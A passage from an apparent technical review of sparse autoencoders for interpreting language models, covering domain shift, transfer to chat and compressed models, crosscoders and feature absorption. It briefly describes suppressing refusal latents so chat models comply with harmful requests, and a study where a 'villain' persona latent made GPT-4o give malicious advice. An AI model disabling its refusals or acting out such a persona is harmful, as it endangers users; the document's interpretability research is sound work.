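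Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish missing directions from a second cause, errors by the encoder, which calculates all activation values in one quick step. A slower search for each activation can find a better combination of the same directions. If that search finds the concept, the dictionary already covers it, so more training text is not the remedy.

### Training on one subject

One remedy for missing concepts is to train the autoencoder on text where they are common. If Croatian makes up 1 token in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000, the gain from the hypothetical latent above rises from 0.0001 to 1.

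O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, less than an eightieth of the number used to train the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of equal width at every L0. Their latents included ones specific to taste sensations and to infectious mononucleosis.

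They conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a subject. That goes beyond the evidence, which covers only one subject. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Some of the improvement could come from learning the format of exam questions, and might not carry over to a chatbot's conversation with a patient.

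Muhamed and colleagues started from an existing SAE instead. For physics, they used a 16K SAE for the first Gemma 2B model. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers, used ordinary embeddings to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web collection, and trained the SAE further on that text. The resulting SAE added less loss on physics text than one they had trained further on the whole web collection, and it had latents for more of the rare physics words. The training took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors.

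The SAEs were tested on physics instructions as well as physics papers, to see whether they had learned the subject or only the style of the papers. Choosing the training text by keywords worked fairly well for the papers but poorly for the instructions. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved the results on papers but worsened them on instructions.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare, badly reconstructed examples count for more. If L₁ to L_N are the losses on N examples, the usual loss is their average. The tilted loss is

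L_tilted = (1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) ÷ N]

where a larger t gives more weight to the worst examples. Suppose three common examples have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 5. Reducing any one of these by 1 lowers the average by 0.25. With t = 1, reducing the rare example's loss lowers the tilted loss by 0.91, and reducing a common one's lowers it by only 0.01. The resulting latents find rare concepts more often but are less precise.

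Muhamed and colleagues tested their specialised SAEs by trying to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related latents raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group the classifier got wrong most often. To choose which latents to remove, they used a dataset with men and women in both jobs, which people often don't have in practice.

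Training an SAE further can change what its existing latents respond to, so the old labels may no longer fit. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second SAE on the first one's reconstruction errors in the new domain. The full reconstruction at each token is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. Only the second SAE's latents need new labels.

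### Checks on new text

Before using an SAE on a new kind of text, a user can compare its FVU and L0 on a sample of that text with those on a sample that resembles the training data. As a rough guide, Kissane and colleagues found that moving from the Pile to chats raised the Pile SAE's FVU by 28% and its L0 by 19%. Moving from chats to the Pile raised the chat SAE's FVU by 37% and its L0 by 25%. Since the Pile SAE had no good latent for refusals, a rise of this size is a reason for caution.

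Both numbers can mislead:

- FVU also depends on how varied the texts are. If the average squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 10, FVU is 2.5%. For a set of answers to a single question, the variance might be only 5, and the same error would give an FVU of 5%. It helps to compare the squared errors too.
- L0 cannot drift in an SAE that still uses TopK, such as those in Qwen-Scope, because it always keeps the same number of latents. The check works for JumpReLU SAEs and for any others that use thresholds.
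- An average over a long reasoning trace can hide problems near the end, so it is worth calculating both numbers separately for early and late tokens.

A good FVU does not guarantee useful latents. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* by changing the model instead of the text. They trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five rounds, and an SAE trained on the original model became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations. Training the SAE further on each new version of the model mostly restored the reconstruction. But classifiers that used only its one, two or five best latents still did worse than they did for a control model trained on real text. Classifiers that used all the latents recovered, so the information was still there but spread over more latents. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect varied between layers.

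Gupte and colleagues explain this with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity rule. Let the columns of W be its directions, at right angles to each other, so that the reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. Rotating the directions among themselves by a matrix Q gives

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

A concept that used to give one latent a value of 2 may now give two latents values of about 1.4 each. Measuring FVU cannot detect this change because the reconstruction is exactly the same.

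The labels therefore need their own check. For each latent that matters to a conclusion, a person or an LLM judge can read 50 texts in which it is active and 50 in which it is not, without knowing which are which. If 40 of the 50 active texts have the property the label describes, precision is about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. If precision is low but the active texts have something else in common, a new label may be enough.

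Recall is harder to measure. Suppose the latent is active in 100 of 10,000 texts and 80 of those have the property. If just one of the 50 sampled inactive texts also has it, the best estimate is that 2% of all 9,900 inactive texts do, or 198. The latent would then have found only 29% of the texts with the property. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly found, in experiments with images, that features that correctly ignored unfamiliar images could still be poor at recognising familiar ones.

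If a property is rare, even 50 inactive texts may not include an example of it. A user can instead add known examples to the collection, as Jiang and colleagues did with Croatian texts. If no latent activates more often on ten added Croatian texts than on the rest of the collection, finding no Croatian in the original collection is not evidence that there was none.

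## Can an SAE be attached to a different model?

The tests so far changed the text but kept the host model. People who study a chat model, a fine-tuned copy or a compressed version often find that the only published SAE is for the original model. They can still feed their model's activations into it, but it will return latents with familiar labels whether or not the labels still fit. In most published tests, reusing the SAE this way works fairly well for models closely related to the host, such as a chat model made from it. Using it on an unrelated model requires a learned translation between the two models' activations.

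### From a base model to its chat version

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues took three pairs of base and chat models, trained one SAE on the middle layer of each model using text from the Pile, and swapped the SAEs within each pair. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE gave nearly the same loss as the chat SAE, though it used more latents per token. The swap also worked for Qwen1.5 0.5B, but it failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much.

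These results exclude extremely large activations, which the swapped SAEs could not reconstruct. Fewer than 1% of tokens had them, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. Including them would have distorted the averages, because one bad reconstruction causes further errors downstream.

The main test also used text without chat formatting. In a smaller test on about 50 instructions with Mistral's own answers, both SAEs reconstructed the activations less well than on the Pile, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE.

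Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs for the chat model on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, but put the chat model's turn markers around them, so the two sets of SAEs differ mainly in the model they were trained on. They then had the chat model write 1,024 answers and used each SAE to reconstruct the activations. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs, but the gap in FVU was larger.

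### Why the loss can stay low

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already had, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. An SAE trained on the base model can't reconstruct the new features, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises while the loss hardly changes.

In an invented example, the base model's activations have a variance of 100 and the SAE misses 20 of it, for an FVU of 20%. Chat training adds a feature with a variance of 5, and the SAE misses all of it, so the FVU rises to 25 ÷ 105, or 23.8%. If each unit of error adds 0.01 to the loss in the old directions and 0.001 in the new one, the loss added by the SAE rises only from 0.200 to 0.205.

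A feature can also matter a great deal at one token but barely change the average loss. Suppose the first token of a chat model's answer determines whether it refuses, and losing the refusal feature adds 2 to the loss at that token. Over a 400-token answer, the average loss rises by only 0.005. A low added loss is therefore good evidence that the base SAE keeps what the model needs to write ordinary text, but weak evidence about rare decisions, which are often what someone checking a chatbot cares about.

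The added loss is even harder to interpret on the user's side of a conversation, where Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base SAE sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. They attribute this to chat training, which rewards a model for good answers rather than for predicting what users will write.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Refusals are a good test for a base SAE because models learn to refuse during chat training. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for latents whose directions were close to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Setting these latents to negative values made both chat models comply with harmful requests they would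 otherwise have refused. The base SAEs evidently contained directions that the chat models use to refuse.

The match was not perfect, however. Yeo and colleagues took the Gemma SAEs for five layers, trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and compared how well the original and further-trained versions reconstructed the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the refusal direction was 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the further-trained one, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the direction that a rescaled reconstruction can explain, which is 74% for the base SAE and 96% for the further-trained one.

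The further training also reduced the added loss, much more on the chat model's own answers than on the Pile:

| Layer | Answers: base SAE | Answers: after training on chats | Pile: base SAE | Pile: after training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.146 |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.329 |
| 15 | 0.146 | 0.022 | 0.128 | 0.075 |
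| 16 | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.194 | 0.125 |

On the answers, the base SAE added five times as much loss on average. Yeo and colleagues nevertheless call the difference slight and unimportant for their purpose, since they selected latents on prompts instead of answers. They also report the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (loss with the activation deleted − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with the activation deleted − loss without the SAE)

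By this measure, both SAEs recover at least 98% on the answers. But deleting a layer's whole residual stream ruins the model, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If deletion raised the loss by 12, average added losses of 0.149 and 0.029 would count as 98.8% and 99.8% recovered. Kissane and colleagues, who used the same kind of measure for Mistral, also call the baseline very unrealistic. The added loss is therefore more informative than a high share recovered.

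It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the SAE to the chat model and how much from the conversations in its new training text. In Kissane and colleagues' later comparison of web text and chats, the choice of training text mattered more for the refusal direction than the choice between base and chat model.

### The deepest layers

Chat training may not affect all layers equally. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs on the base version and on the version trained to follow instructions, then inserted both kinds into the instruction-trained version.

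At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE added much more loss than the other. The same happened when the model wrote 30-token answers. The tests skipped layers 24 to 26, so the difference could begin at any layer from 24 to 27.

Ordinary language models may behave the same way. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which further training mostly changed the upper layers. But most direct tests of borrowed SAEs have not covered those layers. Kissane and colleagues used middle layers, and the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope are for layers 9, 20 and 31 of a model with 42. Someone who has to borrow a base SAE is therefore safer with one for a middle layer.

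### A case where a borrowed SAE was enough

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE trained on another model to find out why a small amount of training had made a model malicious. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, and the resulting models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

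The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after the extra training, using 44 prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations to see which ones caused harmful answers.

The most effective latent was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad examples suppressed such answers. The rise in this latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Its activation rose noticeably even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero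 on the test for misalignment.

The effect of training GPT-4o on bad advice fits the idea that further training mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. GPT-4o had learned about villains in pretraining, so the SAE had a latent for them, and training on bad advice made the model use that feature more. An SAE trained on the pretrained model could miss a behaviour that depends on new directions learned in later training.

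Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy because the extra training was short and they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for. They expect that longer training may require a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once.

### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder has one set of latents for both models. Each latent j has a single activation value f_j but two directions, one for each model:

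base activation ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ f_j d_j(chat) + constant

If the base direction of a latent has length zero, the latent only helps to rebuild the chat model's activations. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that chat training had created the feature. They compared the lengths of the two directions with

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) ÷ max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

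which is 1 for a latent that belongs only to the chat model, 0 for one that belongs only to the base model, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both.

Minder and colleagues showed that many of these apparently new features are artefacts of the crosscoder's training. The usual crosscoder has an L1 penalty of f_j × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖), which can produce these artefacts in two ways.

First, it can shrink a direction to nothing even though the feature is present. In an invented case, a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, f_j is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. Giving the base direction a length of r costs

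(0.2 − r)² + 0.5r

which is 0.04 at r = 0 and 0.10 at r = 0.2. Training therefore sets the base length to zero. For the chat direction, the cheapest length is 0.75. The value of Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of the strength.

The second artefact is that a feature both models share can be split into two latents, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction. The correct solution is a single shared latent, but its L1 penalty is no lower than the pair's because the lengths of the two directions have the same sum in both cases.

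To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the chat direction of each supposedly new latent and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's activations and how much would best fit the chat model's. The ratio of the first amount to the second is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the invented case, it is 0.2. Calculating the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error shows which artefact is responsible, because a shrunken feature remains in the error, while a split one is in the reconstruction, where other latents account for it.

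On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. A crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule did much better. It has no penalty that pushes a direction's length towards zero, and splitting a feature uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one.

Some features did appear to be specific to the chat model. These included latents for questions about the model's own feelings, for false statements by the user, and for different reasons to refuse. About 40% of the chat-specific latents were mainly active on the template tokens that separate the turns of a conversation. A test that uses plain web text or averages over long answers can easily miss these latents. However, a crosscoder can't show whether such a concept is new or an old one that now activates in different places.

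To find out how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain, Minder and colleagues added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predicted next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% near the start of an answer. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start, and the other half closed only 6%.

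These results help explain why base SAEs transfer so well, since many features that looked new were already in the base model. They also suggest that a base SAE is most likely to fail on the template tokens and at the beginning of an answer. The base and chat models' predictions differed more than three times as much in the early tokens as over the whole answer.

### Pruned and quantised models

A compressed copy of the host is another close relative. Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, and quantisation does so by storing every weight with fewer bits. Compression matters for readers as well as for the models under study, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

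Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main components of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Their pruning method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. For example, it would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1, which scores 0.5, before a weight of 0.1 with an input of size 10, which scores 1.

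They then compared four SAEs on the pruned Gemma: the original from Gemma Scope, two copies of it with 25% and 50% of the SAE's own weights removed, and one newly trained on the pruned model. These are the results for the residual stream at layer 12:

| | Original SAE | 25% removed | 50% removed | Newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 86.7% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Cosine similarity to the true activation | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.898 | 0.938 |
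| Added loss | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The new SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than the original but added more loss. The second column's small advantage over the first is probably meaningless, because most of the published losses look rounded to steps of about 0.016. Removing weights from the SAE makes it smaller but shows no sign of helping it fit the pruned model.

For the output of the MLP, a component inside each layer, the original SAE explained 63% of the variance and the new one explained 75%, so reusing an SAE worked better on the residual stream.

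Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili also tested whether the latents could change one fact about a person or city without changing others. Neither SAE was better overall. In the residual stream, the new SAE scored higher for all three facts about cities, such as a city's country, while the original SAE scored higher for all three facts about Nobel laureates, such as the prize field.

Some of the differences in this comparison may come from the training text or other details of training instead of the pruning. The new SAE was trained on the Pile. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili say Gemma Scope was too, but Lieberum and colleagues trained it on Google's own pretraining data. The results still support trying an existing SAE for the full model on a pruned copy before training a new one.

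There is much less evidence about quantised models, which Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili leave to future work. Lieberum and colleagues found that running both Gemma 2 and its SAEs with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference. But many people run large models with 8 or 4 bits per weight, which changes the weights far more. To check whether an SAE still works, they can run the same few hundred texts through the full and quantised models, if they have access to both, and compare the FVU and the active latents.

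### Unrelated models

Moving an SAE between unrelated models fails for more basic reasons. If the activations have different lengths, such as 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, the SAE won't run. If the lengths match, it will run, but the same direction in activation space represents different things in the two models.

In the toy example from the beginning, a token in a recipe had the activation (1.6, 1.3, 3.0), and the SAE's two active latents were "cooking" and "instructions". Suppose another model represents the same information but stores the three numbers in a different order, as (3.0, 1.6, 1.3). The SAE now computes 3.08 for "instructions", 3.0 for "numbers" and only 1.3 for "cooking". It keeps the two largest, so "numbers" replaces "cooking" in the description of the recipe. The FVU rises from 1.9% to 44%, so checking the reconstruction would reveal the mistake,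 but the labels themselves look reasonable.

Models with different tokenisers may also split the same text differently. One may treat "strawberry" as a single token, while another splits it into "straw" and "berry". To compare the two models, a researcher first has to decide which activations to pair, for example those at tokens that end at the same point in the text.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a simple map from one model's activations to those of a model of a different size, a technique called stitching. They reason that if two models represent enough features as directions in similarly organised spaces, a simple map should carry those features across.

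With x for the small model's activation and y for the large model's, the two maps have the form

y ≈ Ax + c and x ≈ By + e

The matrices A and B and the offsets c and e come from activations of both models on the same text. Putting the maps around the small model's SAE gives an SAE for the large one:

a = σ(W_enc(By + e) + b_enc)

ŷ = A(W_dec a + b_dec) + c

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary SAE with encoder matrix W_enc B and decoder matrix A W_dec. It has the same number of latents, and each latent can keep its label as a first guess.

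The maps are small compared with an SAE. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, for example, A would have 8.3 million entries, while the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE for the 9B model has about 117 million weights. But the translated directions would span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, and whatever the model represents in the rest would stay in the reconstruction error.

A translated SAE is therefore more promising as a starting point for training than as a finished product. Chen and colleagues found that small and large models learn very similar representation spaces, and that starting from a small model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

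Another approach keeps each SAE on its own model and matches latents between the two. Lan, Torr and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) by pairing latents whose activation values correlate on the same text. They found significant similarities between the features of different models. Users could apply a latent's label to its match in the other SAE, but this doesn't save any training, because each model still needs its own SAE. If a latent has no match, the second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it, since even two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features.

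A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it learns both models' directions together. In principle it can also connect unrelated models, because each model has its own encoder and decoder weights. Researchers still have to pair the two models' tokens and check the model-specific latents for artefacts, as in the comparison of base and chat models.

### Cheap repairs

A little further training is often enough to fix an SAE that fits a new model badly. Kissane and colleagues continued training their base SAE for Mistral on the chat model's activations from 5 million tokens. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer latents per token. The test included the extreme activations that had caused the base SAE to fail.

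A small research group can process five million tokens. At 4 bytes per number, the activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B would take up only about 72 gigabytes. Running the model is the most demanding step, but it also takes far less time for a small sample.

Kissane and colleagues used the Pile for this training, which adapted the SAE to the new model but not to conversations. The further training by Yeo and colleagues adapted an SAE to both. To examine a chatbot's behaviour, it makes sense to train on the chat model's own conversations, including the template tokens.

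Neither group checked whether the latents kept their meaning, and Kissane and colleagues note that a repaired SAE would be less useful if its latents were harder to interpret than those of a new one.

Researchers can also adapt the model instead of the SAE. Low-rank adaptation keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Training this correction with the SAE's reconstruction inserted at its layer can make the rest of the model compensate for the reconstruction errors. This can help in experiments that run the model with the SAE in place, but it does not make the SAE better at interpreting the original model, because its dictionary still lacks the missing features.

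## What can be present when a feature stays silent?

When people count or search texts with an SAE, they take an inactive latent to mean that the concept is absent. Sometimes the dictionary has no latent for the concept because the concept was too rare in the training text. But even a latent with a sensible label can be inactive on a text where the concept is clearly present. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent. Another latent may have activated instead, several latents may share the concept, the latent may be unreliable, or the information may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

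### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that respond to the first letter of a word. This is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word, and a model has to use the information when asked to name the letter. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) detects the S. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, is active instead.

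Latent 1085 carries the information about the S. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's is, but it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they did the same to any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

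The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is then s + w, and an SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Active on "short" | Number active | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | w | both | 2 | 2 |
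| Absorbed | s | (s + w) ÷ √2 | latent 2 only | 1 | 1.41 |

The absorbed version has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. The two versions behave identically on all words with S except "short". In the absorbed version, latent 1 must be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include s twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small SAE and four artificial features, one present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed version. This lowers the average number of latents needed for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 per activation, but also lowers the recall of the common feature's latent from 100% to 80%.

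The same can happen wherever a specific feature implies a general one. For example, if an SAE has a latent for apologies about a broken link, its general "apologies" latent might stay inactive in answers that contain them. The general latent's dashboard would not show this gap, because all its examples would still be apologies.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues took words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. They counted a case of absorption if all the main latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or a main latent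 is still weakly active. We can also infer little from it about how common absorption is for properties such as politeness or refusal, which do not have a known answer for every word.

### Splitting

Chanin and colleagues also found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several latents each cover part of one concept. It is more common in wider SAEs because they have room for finer distinctions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general.

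One way to measure splitting is to train a classifier on the single best latent for a property, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues counted each extra latent as part of the split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. The second latent clearly did so for the letter L but made almost no difference for N.

Split latents are easier to deal with than absorbed ones because each part is visible and can have an accurate label. But splitting can still hide a difference between two models. Suppose the share of answers that offer further help is eight percentage points higher for chatbot A than for chatbot B, and the SAE has a separate latent for each of four ways of wording the offer. If the difference is spread evenly, each latent differs by only two points. Jiang and colleagues' procedure drops differences below three points, so it would drop all four latents even though each works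 perfectly.

### Latents that miss close matches

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably latents activate on new texts similar to those that normally activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 short activating texts and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, working from the texts rather than from labels, which can be wrong. If the examples all mentioned watermelons, the new texts would too. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

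The main test used 2,061 suitable latents from a sample of 10,000, taken from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new, closely matching texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 of the missed texts with the original examples and rated 79% as indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83% of the genuine activating texts mixed in as a control.

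Average sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65K latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 were more sensitive. This complicates choosing an SAE, because a wider one is more likely to have a latent for a rare concept but less likely to activate that latent every time the concept appears.

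These averages probably overstate how complete the latents are. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened, which excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65K and 79% at a width of one million. The new texts also imitated examples chosen mainly because they activated the latent strongly. If every example for a latent labelled "apologies" contained "I'm sorry", the latent could have perfect sensitivity and still miss every "I apologise".

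Absorption accounts for some missed texts, but latents can also fall silent when unrelated features occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this with artificial features. Some latents that were active when features appeared alone became inactive when two were combined, while few unexpected latents became active. The paper suggests feature hedging as a possible cause, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes parts of several features into one latent. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and measures 1 for an English apology. If French text lowers the measurement by 0.6, a French apology measures only 0.4 and the latent misses it.

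### Structure in the reconstruction error

Anything the active latents don't represent ends up in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this error is surprisingly predictable. For SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, they fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. Predictions of the error's size alone were better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

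In the toy recipe example, the error was 0.5 times the direction of the missing safety warning. The activation's component along that direction was also 0.5, so a linear map could have predicted the error from the activation. The predictable part of a real SAE's error may similarly contain features that the SAE has not learned.

Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. If B is the fitted map, its share of the total variance is

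FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x explained by the reconstruction and the predicted error together. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this share stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider with the same L0. The wider SAEs reduced the predictable part of the error and left the rest almost unchanged.

The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. But the nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions, since both parts contributed to the added loss roughly in proportion to their size.

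A slower, more accurate search for the best combination of latents reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. Wider SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. A wider SAE is therefore unlikely to fix a poor reconstruction of a passage, and an inactive latent there is especially weak evidence that the feature is absent.

### Features that are not single directions

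An SAE describes an activation as a sum of separate directions, which may not suit every concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and that the months form a circle too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calendar arithmetic. When the researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle, the models shifted towards the answer for the new day.

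A circle lies in a plane, so describing a point on it exactly usually takes two active latents. The sparsity penalty makes that expensive, and the SAE is likely to learn many latents that each cover a small part of the circle instead. If n latents are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, a point halfway between two of them loses a share of its squared length equal to

sin²(180° ÷ n)

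With seven latents, the figure is 19%. None of the seven represents "day of the week" in general, and their labels do not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and examining each group's combined reconstruction.

It is less clear that models use the space between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60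 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. If so, seven latents could represent these states with little loss, since few activations would fall between them. The result may not apply to numbers, colours or places, where intermediate values make more sense.

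### How missed cases distort a comparison

Missed cases matter most when they are more common in one model's answers than in another's. In the invented example below, chatbots A and B each wrote 1,000 answers. A latent for apologies has no false alarms and an overall recall of 60% in every row.

| Answers with an apology (A, B) | Recall (A, B) | Latent active (A, B) | True difference, A − B | Measured difference |
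|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300 | 60%, 60% | 180, 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 300, 300 | 80%, 40% | 240, 120 | 0 | +12 points |
| 300, 450 | 60%, 60% | 180, 270 | −15 points | −9 points |
| 300, 450 | 80%, 47% | 240, 210 | −15 points | +3 points |

If p is the true frequency and r the recall, the measured difference is

Δ = r_A p_A − r_B p_B

A real difference looks smaller but keeps its direction if recall is equal, but if it is unequal, a difference can appear where there is none, or a real one can be reversed. This could happen if B often apologises for broken links and a more specific latent has absorbed those apologies.

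An LLM judge that reads the answers would catch the false difference in the second row and reject the last row's suggestion that A apologises more. But someone searching for habits distinctive of B would never send the last row's latent to the judge, because it appears less often in B's answers. B's real tendency to apologise would go unnoticed unless another latent revealed it.

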